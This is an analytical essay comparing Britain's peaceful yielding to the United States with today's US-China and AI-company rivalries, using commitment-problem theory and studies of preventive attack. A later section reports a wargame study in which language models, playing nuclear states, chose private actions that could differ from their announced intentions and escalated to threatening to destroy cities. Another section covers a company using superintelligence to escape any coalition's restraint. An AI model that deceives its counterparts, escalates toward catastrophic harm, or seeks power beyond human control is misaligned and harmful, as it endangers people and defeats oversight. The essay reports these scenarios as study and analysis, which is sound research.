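Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, applies British history to AI in an October 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, written with Schmidt and the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen. In the Chinese translation on the site Huxiu (2026), they argue that the United States and China have each built a new kind of empire. Other countries depend on the models, chips and capital that the two control, much as the world once depended on Britain's coaling stations, telegraph cables and currency. They add that empires rarely fall to a challenger and more often exhaust themselves trying to hold on.

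They illustrate this with two episodes of British decline. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of Britain's fleet obsolete and let Germany compete almost from scratch. The race that followed nearly doubled British naval spending between 1900 and 1914, as the government took on new costs such as old-age pensions. After 1945 the debts of two world wars and the cost of a welfare state forced Britain to give up imperial assets. They infer that the outcome may depend more on who can afford the AI race than on who first builds AI as capable as a human. They think a great power can have only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare. By the site's summary of their figures, the United States already spent more on interest in 2024 (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion).

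Both countries are in Britain's position in this comparison, but neither has a solvent ally like the one Britain had in 1945. The comparison is therefore a theory of how a leading power weakens, and it gives little guidance on whether the next one takes over peacefully. The *Dreadnought* example supports the essay's point about money better than its point about lost leads. Britain spent heavily on the race but won it, and still had more of the new battleships than Germany in 1914.

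The debt argument has a weakness too. The economist Andrew Watt, responding to the essay on Substack, objects that debt is not a crushing burden for a state that issues the currency it borrows in. This matters for the British parallel because the United States borrows in its own currency, while Britain's most urgent problem in 1941 and 1945 was a shortage of dollars, which it could not print.

Ferguson has also used British decline to predict conflict. In *Niall Ferguson on why the end of America’s empire won’t be peaceful*, written for The Economist during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, he compared America's position with Britain's after the First World War, when, as Churchill complained, politicians refused to face unpleasant facts. Britain went on to face Hitler, but an earlier generation had made the concessions to Washington, so the lesson a writer draws from British history depends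 a good deal on the decade they pick.

### Little sense of sameness

Schake argues that the first obstacle to repeating the Anglo-American handover is that Americans and Chinese do not see each other as alike. The sense of sameness that gave Salisbury's government room to compromise "bears little resemblance" to how the two countries regard each other now. She also argues that a dominant state reshapes the international order to match its own politics. She expects a Chinese order to bring "privileges rather than rights, power rather than law, fealty rather than alliance". Britain could expect an American order to be broadly familiar, so it had less to fear from losing its dominance.

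She does not think this makes war unavoidable. The United States could decline to contest China's rise. It would then give up first place without violence, abandon its allies and learn to live under Chinese rules. But she thinks the United States should contest China's rise if it still believes in the existing order.

Mastro doubts that ideology matters this much. She argues that China's national interests do not come from its form of government and that a democratic China would also want to push American forces out of its region and weaken American alliances. Britain's 1907 settlement with tsarist Russia, an autocracy, is a better answer to Schake. A similar settlement between Washington and Beijing would be worth having, but each would still worry about what the other might do once it was stronger.

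Schake's contrast may not be permanent either. Jude Blanchette, the fourth contributor to the exchange, argued that China's turn towards tighter Party control from the mid-2000s resulted from particular events and could have gone otherwise. But he did not expect it to reverse soon, and worried that officials who dare not contradict Xi would make miscalculation in a crisis more likely.

### Allies and Taiwan

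Schake considers the attitude of China's neighbours the most important difference. They prefer the present order to China's alternatives and have chosen to ally with the United States. Britain had no such allies in the Americas in 1895. Venezuela had asked Washington for help against Britain, and Canada, which did want British protection, had no say over its own foreign relations. Britain could therefore withdraw from the hemisphere without breaking a promise to any independent state. If the United States withdrew from Asia, it would break promises to several, some of which might then build nuclear weapons or fight on their own.

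The allies' preference is less settled than this suggests, as Allison points out in reply. China was already the largest trading partner of every American ally in Asia when he wrote, and he quotes the prime minister of Singapore on the fear of being "coerced to choose" between the two powers. He also asks whether a clearer ranking of interests would lead Washington to invest more in Japan, South Korea and India. If so, Britain's example supports stronger alliances in Asia, since Britain made its concessions to gather strength against the rival it feared most. But allies can also draw their protectors into wars. Allison told Tiezzi that third parties have often set off wars between rising and ruling powers, as a Serbian assassin did in 1914.

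The comparison with Britain is weakest on Taiwan. Xi told Trump in May that Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries, and that mishandling it would lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Nothing Britain gave up between 1895 and 1903 was comparable. Taiwan has more than 23 million people and an elected government, and most of its people do not want to be ruled from Beijing. Canada is a closer parallel, but Washington never demanded it, whereas China has openly demanded Taiwan for decades.

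China's claim to Taiwan is in some ways easier for Washington to live with than an American demand for Canada would have been for Britain, because Taiwan is not American territory and Washington has no treaty obligation to defend it. The United States and China have avoided war over the island by leaving its final status unresolved, and in May Xi called peace across the Taiwan Strait the "biggest common denominator" between them. Accommodation might therefore mean leaving the question open, with Washington discouraging a declaration of independence and Beijing refraining from using force. That is much less than Britain conceded, and it would last only as long as China was willing to wait.

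AI makes even this harder. Taiwan's factories make the most advanced chips, and Huxiu's summary of the Foreign Affairs essay names the island's chip industry as a war risk because TSMC, the chip manufacturer, is still irreplaceable. Britain could give up the Alaskan inlets in 1903 because nothing essential to its power depended on them. Allison advises American leaders to separate needs from wants, but his rule does not settle which Taiwan is, and the chips bring it closer to a need.

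### Conceding first place

Mastro raises a more basic objection. If Britain kept the peace by giving way, the United States would have to do the same to follow the precedent, and she hopes that this is "not currently on the table". She argues that, for an American strategist, a transfer of leadership to China would be a failure even if it was peaceful. More useful cases would be ones where a leading power kept its position without a war. The Cold War is one, but she observes that the United States conceded the Soviet Union a sphere of influence, which it has been unwilling to do for China.

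By 1903 Britain had conceded one region, yet it remained a leading world power for another generation. Likewise, a smaller American role in East Asia would not have to mean Chinese leadership everywhere. Mastro herself notes that China gained influence in Central Asia and many African countries largely because the United States was not there. But Washington would lose little by making concessions in such places because Beijing would gain little that it lacks, while both countries have most at stake in East Asia.

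Wang suggests that the argument about succession is out of date because much of China's rise has already happened, and that the question now is whether each country can accommodate the other's ambitions. Xi made a similar point at the White House when he said that Chinese rejuvenation and making America great again "can go hand in hand." Such coexistence between equals may well be the most realistic hope, but Britain and the United States did not stay equals for long.

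American voters may also narrow Washington's choices. *The End of Primacy Without Pain* (Wertheim, 2026) argues that the country's foreign-policy aims have become more demanding while Americans have wanted more attention to problems at home. If public support for global leadership keeps falling, Washington could concede ground through neglect, whereas Britain chose what to give up and wrote its concessions into treaties.

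### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons, which did not exist in 1895, may favour peace. Gao, vice-president of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, argues that Allison's conclusions cannot apply to two countries with nuclear weapons because every war Allison studied was conventional. The United States could not defeat China without terrible damage to itself, so Gao speaks of an "inevitable peace".

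Gao is right about the wars. But the Case File includes the Cold War among its peaceful rivalries, so the project did not overlook nuclear rivals. The Cold War supports Gao on the outcome, though it offers little evidence about a change in the leading power.

A ruling power with a secure nuclear arsenal also has much less reason to fear invasion than Britain had in 1914, even after a rival has overtaken it, so it should have fewer vital interests. This helps the United States more than it helps Taiwan or Japan, which have no nuclear weapons and depend on an American promise to take risks for them.

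The word "inevitable" goes too far. Allison mentioned in the Tiezzi interview that China attacked Soviet forces in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. The fighting stayed limited, which fits the view that nuclear states avoid all-out war with each other, but it shows that they sometimes shoot at each other. A limited clash over Taiwan would be harder to contain because both sides care far more about the island than the Soviet Union and China cared about a stretch of border.

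Gao's own conditions for peace are not very reassuring either. He says that China must be strong and its army invincible, and that the United States must recognize both. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz similarly justified the German fleet as strong enough to make Britain hesitate to go to war, and Britain responded by building more ships. Nuclear weapons deter war more reliably than battleships did, but Gao also points with pride to China's growing navy and to shipyards that he credits with 260 times America's capacity, and an American admiral would notice these first.

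Finally, he complains that Americans who believe in the Trap may decide to fight early, while they are still ahead. Salisbury's regret about the American Civil War suggests that a ruling power's leaders can think this way even without the theory.

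## When power shifts fast or passes to a company

A declining state can have a reason to attack even if both sides know exactly how strong they are and a peaceful deal would leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, attributes this to a commitment problem, an argument Robert Powell later developed. A rising state would promise to be generous later in return for peace now, but nothing will force it to keep its word once it is stronger.

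### A worked example

Imagine that two states are dividing a prize worth 1 today and will divide another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both. The declining state would win a war today with probability p₁ and a war tomorrow with probability p₂, and either war would cost it c. Fighting today is therefore worth 2p₁ − c to it. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will offer just enough to make fighting pointless, which is p₂ − c. So the declining state attacks today, even if its rival offers it the whole of today's prize, when

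2p₁ − c > 1 + p₂ − c

Suppose that war does 0.1 of damage and that the declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today. It attacks if its chance tomorrow will be below 0.4. At 0.3, for example, fighting now is worth 1.3 to it and peace at most 1.2. Both sides would do better than by fighting if the declining state took all of today's prize and 0.35 of tomorrow's. But tomorrow the rising state will need to hand over only 0.2, and both know this in advance. A state with only a 0.2 chance of winning today never attacks, however steep its decline, because war is worth 0.3 to it and today's prize alone is worth 1.

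The example assumes that both sides know the odds, that only a war can stop the decline, and that a victory settles the dispute permanently. It also assumes that war costs the same on either day, which is why c drops out of the comparison. A high enough cost still prevents war. With p₁ at 0.7, any cost above 0.4 makes fighting worse than simply taking today's prize, which helps explain why nuclear weapons favour peace. Speed matters because the danger depends on how far the odds move before the two sides can bargain again. In the example, a drop from 0.7 to 0.3 leads to war, but a drop to 0.5 does not.

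### Britain's missed chance

By 1902, when Salisbury wrote of his regret about the American Civil War, Britain was in the position of the state with a 0.2 chance of winning. "Winning" in the example means ending the other side's rise, which is much harder than beating its navy. In the early 1860s Britain might have helped to split the United States permanently, but forty years later no British victory was likely to do that. The Royal Navy could have shelled New York, but it could not have reached the steel mills of Pittsburgh. So Schake can be right that America would have lost a war over Venezuela even if, as Salisbury thought, Britain's chance to stop its rise had gone.

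The example does not explain why Britain stayed out of the Civil War when the odds were better. Britain may have done so partly because it did not foresee its own decline. In 1862 the United States was divided by war, and few people in London could have known that the American economy would overtake Britain's in about ten years.

The kind of war that a declining state expects to fight also matters. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee examined twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. War was likely if the declining state planned to win by rapid manoeuvre and unlikely if it planned for a war of attrition. This rule predicted the outcome in a large majority of cases. It also fits Britain's position, since a war against a country the size of the United States could hardly have been quick.

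### Months instead of decades

Britain had some seventy years to adjust, from the early 1870s, when the United States passed it in output, to 1945. AI is moving much faster. The evaluator METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), it reported that the length of task a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth in a year, whereas the US Navy took a decade to triple its tonnage. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

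But METR mostly measures software tasks, and a country can lead in those without gaining much power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The country that builds AGI still has to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence. That requires AGI to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, which it won't always do.

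The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its whole economy over several decades, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. Germany led in the chemical industry, one of the most advanced of the new sectors, but it did not become the leading economy. CSET's *National Power After AI* likewise describes industrialization as a change that "unfolded in waves over decades". If AI follows this pattern, when a laboratory builds AGI will matter less than how quickly businesses and armies learn to use it.

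AI could spread faster than machine tools did, since copying software is cheap and the models can help adapt themselves to new jobs. Slow adoption carries risks too. A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" describes how a country that uses AI early could reinvest the gains in better AI and widen its lead. The shift in power would then come more slowly but be harder to reverse.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to surpass people slowly, through a thousand small steps at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. METR's figures are evidence against the slow pace but not against the unevenness. The unevenness may matter more, because many small shifts would give governments more chances to bargain than one large shift would.

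### When the leader pulls ahead

In the British case, the ruling power was losing ground. AI may reverse this, because the United States is both the ruling power and the home of the strongest models. If it pulls further ahead, China becomes the state that fears decline. By power transition theory this should be safe, since a wide gap in strength tends to keep the peace, but the commitment problem suggests that it could be dangerous while the gap is opening. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), if AI brings gradual gains, the country behind would lose more by fighting than by lagging, but if the gains are abrupt and decisive, it must strike while it still can or accept permanent inferiority.

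China could not expect to conquer the United States, but it might only need to stop an AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that sabotage is easy enough that rivals could use it against any bid for AI dominance, and that the threat would deter such bids much as nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. Mazarr doubts this. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and neither would know when the critical moment had come. He says each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

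RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*) identifies four variables that affect the risk: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first to achieve it will stay ahead. By these measures, Britain had little reason to attack the United States in 1900. The shift was slow, Britain would have lost a lot by attacking and would not have stopped American growth, and hardly anyone in London thought war was inevitable.

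*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The worked example suggests this is because the state with the monopoly has the better chance of winning. Much of the danger therefore comes from Washington. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse how and when they might act to keep China from building AGI.

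The first years of the Cold War, which OpenAI considers perhaps the closest historical parallel to AI's effect on security, offer some comfort. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it let the monopoly lapse without attacking the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at first, and a war would have meant fighting the Soviet army across Europe. An AI monopoly might come with easier ways to attack, such as disabling a rival's data centres through their own software.

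In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not make a nuclear-armed country safe to invade, because nobody could rehearse a perfect disarming strike and the defender could use decoys or hide its weapons. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that fear of such a strike could still provoke an attack, even if the fear is mistaken. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that the more convincingly people warn governments about AI, the greater this risk might become.

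A slower shift is not necessarily safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when each side is guessing what the other has, so a quick and open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's case also depends on openness, and neither government has been very open so far.

### Promising restraint

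In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Their hardest case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. They doubt such a lead is technically possible, but think fear of it could cause war.

A promise made before gaining such an advantage is hard to believe because the temptation to break it comes afterwards. A government that planned to exploit its lead would make the same promise as an honest one, and even an honest government might change its mind or lose office. The usual penalties for bad faith would also be weak. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish bad faith by refusing future deals,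 but that only works if they still have something to withhold.

A dispute over Panama Canal tolls tested an American promise to Britain. The United States had promised all nations equal charges in the Hay-Pauncefote Treaty, but in 1912 Congress exempted American ships sailing between American ports. Britain protested, and in 1914 President Woodrow Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption, arguing that the country was too powerful and too self-respecting to twist its own promises just because it could. The stronger state kept its word, but only some shipping tolls were at stake. Patell and Guest worry about a prize worth more than any reputation.

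Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases, in which a rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would last. Reassurance then only has to keep the rival's fear below the point at which war looks worthwhile. In the worked example, the rising state must persuade its rival that it will hand over 0.3 tomorrow instead of 0.2, so a promise that is only partly believable could be enough. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to block certain capabilities. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival even if it later wanted to.

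### A simulated power transition

Language models have now simulated power transitions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Two of the seven scenarios cast one state as a rising power and the other as a "declining hegemon". On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive choice generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

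Payne found that models in every power transition game reasoned about acting before the balance of power shifted, and takes this as support for power transition theory. But the instructions partly produced this result, because they told the rising state that this was its moment and the declining state that looking weak would speed its decline. In one game, Claude cited an instruction that the opportunity "may not come again". The sample is also small, since the power transition games were only some of the nine games without a deadline.

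No model in any of the 21 games chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even a symbolic concession, although the list included Britain's policy of 1895 to 1903. The rules gave them little reason to, because one side's gain was always the other's loss and there was no third power like Germany to make it worth saving strength for another fight.

The effect of deadlines is more relevant to the speed of a power shift. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models, usually going no further than moving nuclear weapons forward. When a game had a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities, and won 75% of the time. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which did not assign rising and declining roles, also found conflict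 in every game with a fixed end. A decisive strategic advantage would resemble a fixed end, because the weaker side could no longer reward or punish the stronger side's actions.

Newer models may behave differently. All of the models have also learned from books about the Cold War, so they may be repeating theories of conflict instead of testing them. Payne answers this objection by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. This shows that the instructions did not fully determine the models' behavior, but it does not show that governments would behave like any of the three.

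### When the rising actor is a company

A company cannot use most of the means by which Britain and the United States settled their quarrels. It has no territory to concede and no ambassador, and its own government can forbid it to make a deal with a foreign power. How much this matters depends on who is losing power to whom. Ferguson's two AI races, between companies and between superpowers, can overlap, because a company could take power from a competitor, its own government or a foreign state.

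A shift in power from one American AI company to another has little in common with 1895. Both companies are under the same law, so if one promises the other a share of its future profits, a court can enforce the contract. No court could have enforced an agreement between Salisbury and Olney. The main danger in the race between companies is the carelessness about safety that Brundage describes.

A shift from a government to a company is harder to dismiss. The LessWrong essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* proposes that a company could use superintelligence to gain so much power that no coalition could restrain it, if it grew faster than those it threatened could recognize the danger and combine. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all expanded faster than their opponents could respond at first, then slowed down and faced a coalition.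 The essay finds early signs of such resistance to Anthropic in a price war begun by Meta, an alliance of large AI companies around openly released models, and Anthropic's disputes with the US government.

The United States itself is a counterexample. It rose slowly, and Britain had decades to organize a coalition against it but chose to make concessions, so having time to resist a rising power doesn't ensure that anyone will. The essay's three examples were all conquering armies, but a company selling something everyone wants might look more like the United States did in 1900, a profitable partner whose growing power seemed tolerable.

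For now, a government facing a powerful AI company is like a declining state that would almost certainly win a conflict with its rising rival. It can license the company, break it up or take it over, and if it expects to lose that ability, it has a reason to act early. In 2026, the US government held back two powerful models while it assessed their risks, which shows that it still has some control. An older example is the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to rule much of India with its own army. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, but the Crown did not take over its territory until 1858, after a major rebellion. A modern AI company has no army, so its government should find it easier to control, unless the government depends on the company's AI for defence.

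Power can also shift between states through a company, as it did in the Anglo-American case. During the First World War the private American bank J. P. Morgan bought supplies for Britain and arranged its loans, but the US government could still cut off the money. In November 1916 the Federal Reserve Board, with Wilson's support, warned American investors against short-term Allied debt, and Morgan had to withdraw a planned issue.

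Patell and Guest give several reasons why China might see American AI companies in this way. The US government could buy advanced capabilities from them, as it has begun to do through military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it might form closer ties with them in future. Rivals may believe such ties exist even if they don't. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

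This leaves a rival with nobody who can fully commit to a deal. A company cannot promise how its government will behave, and a government's promise of restraint means less if companies decide what to build. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that private American companies make many of the key decisions about AI, but expects the government to take a larger role if China starts sabotaging the companies' projects. An attack on a company could therefore bring about the close partnership between company and state that the attacker feared.
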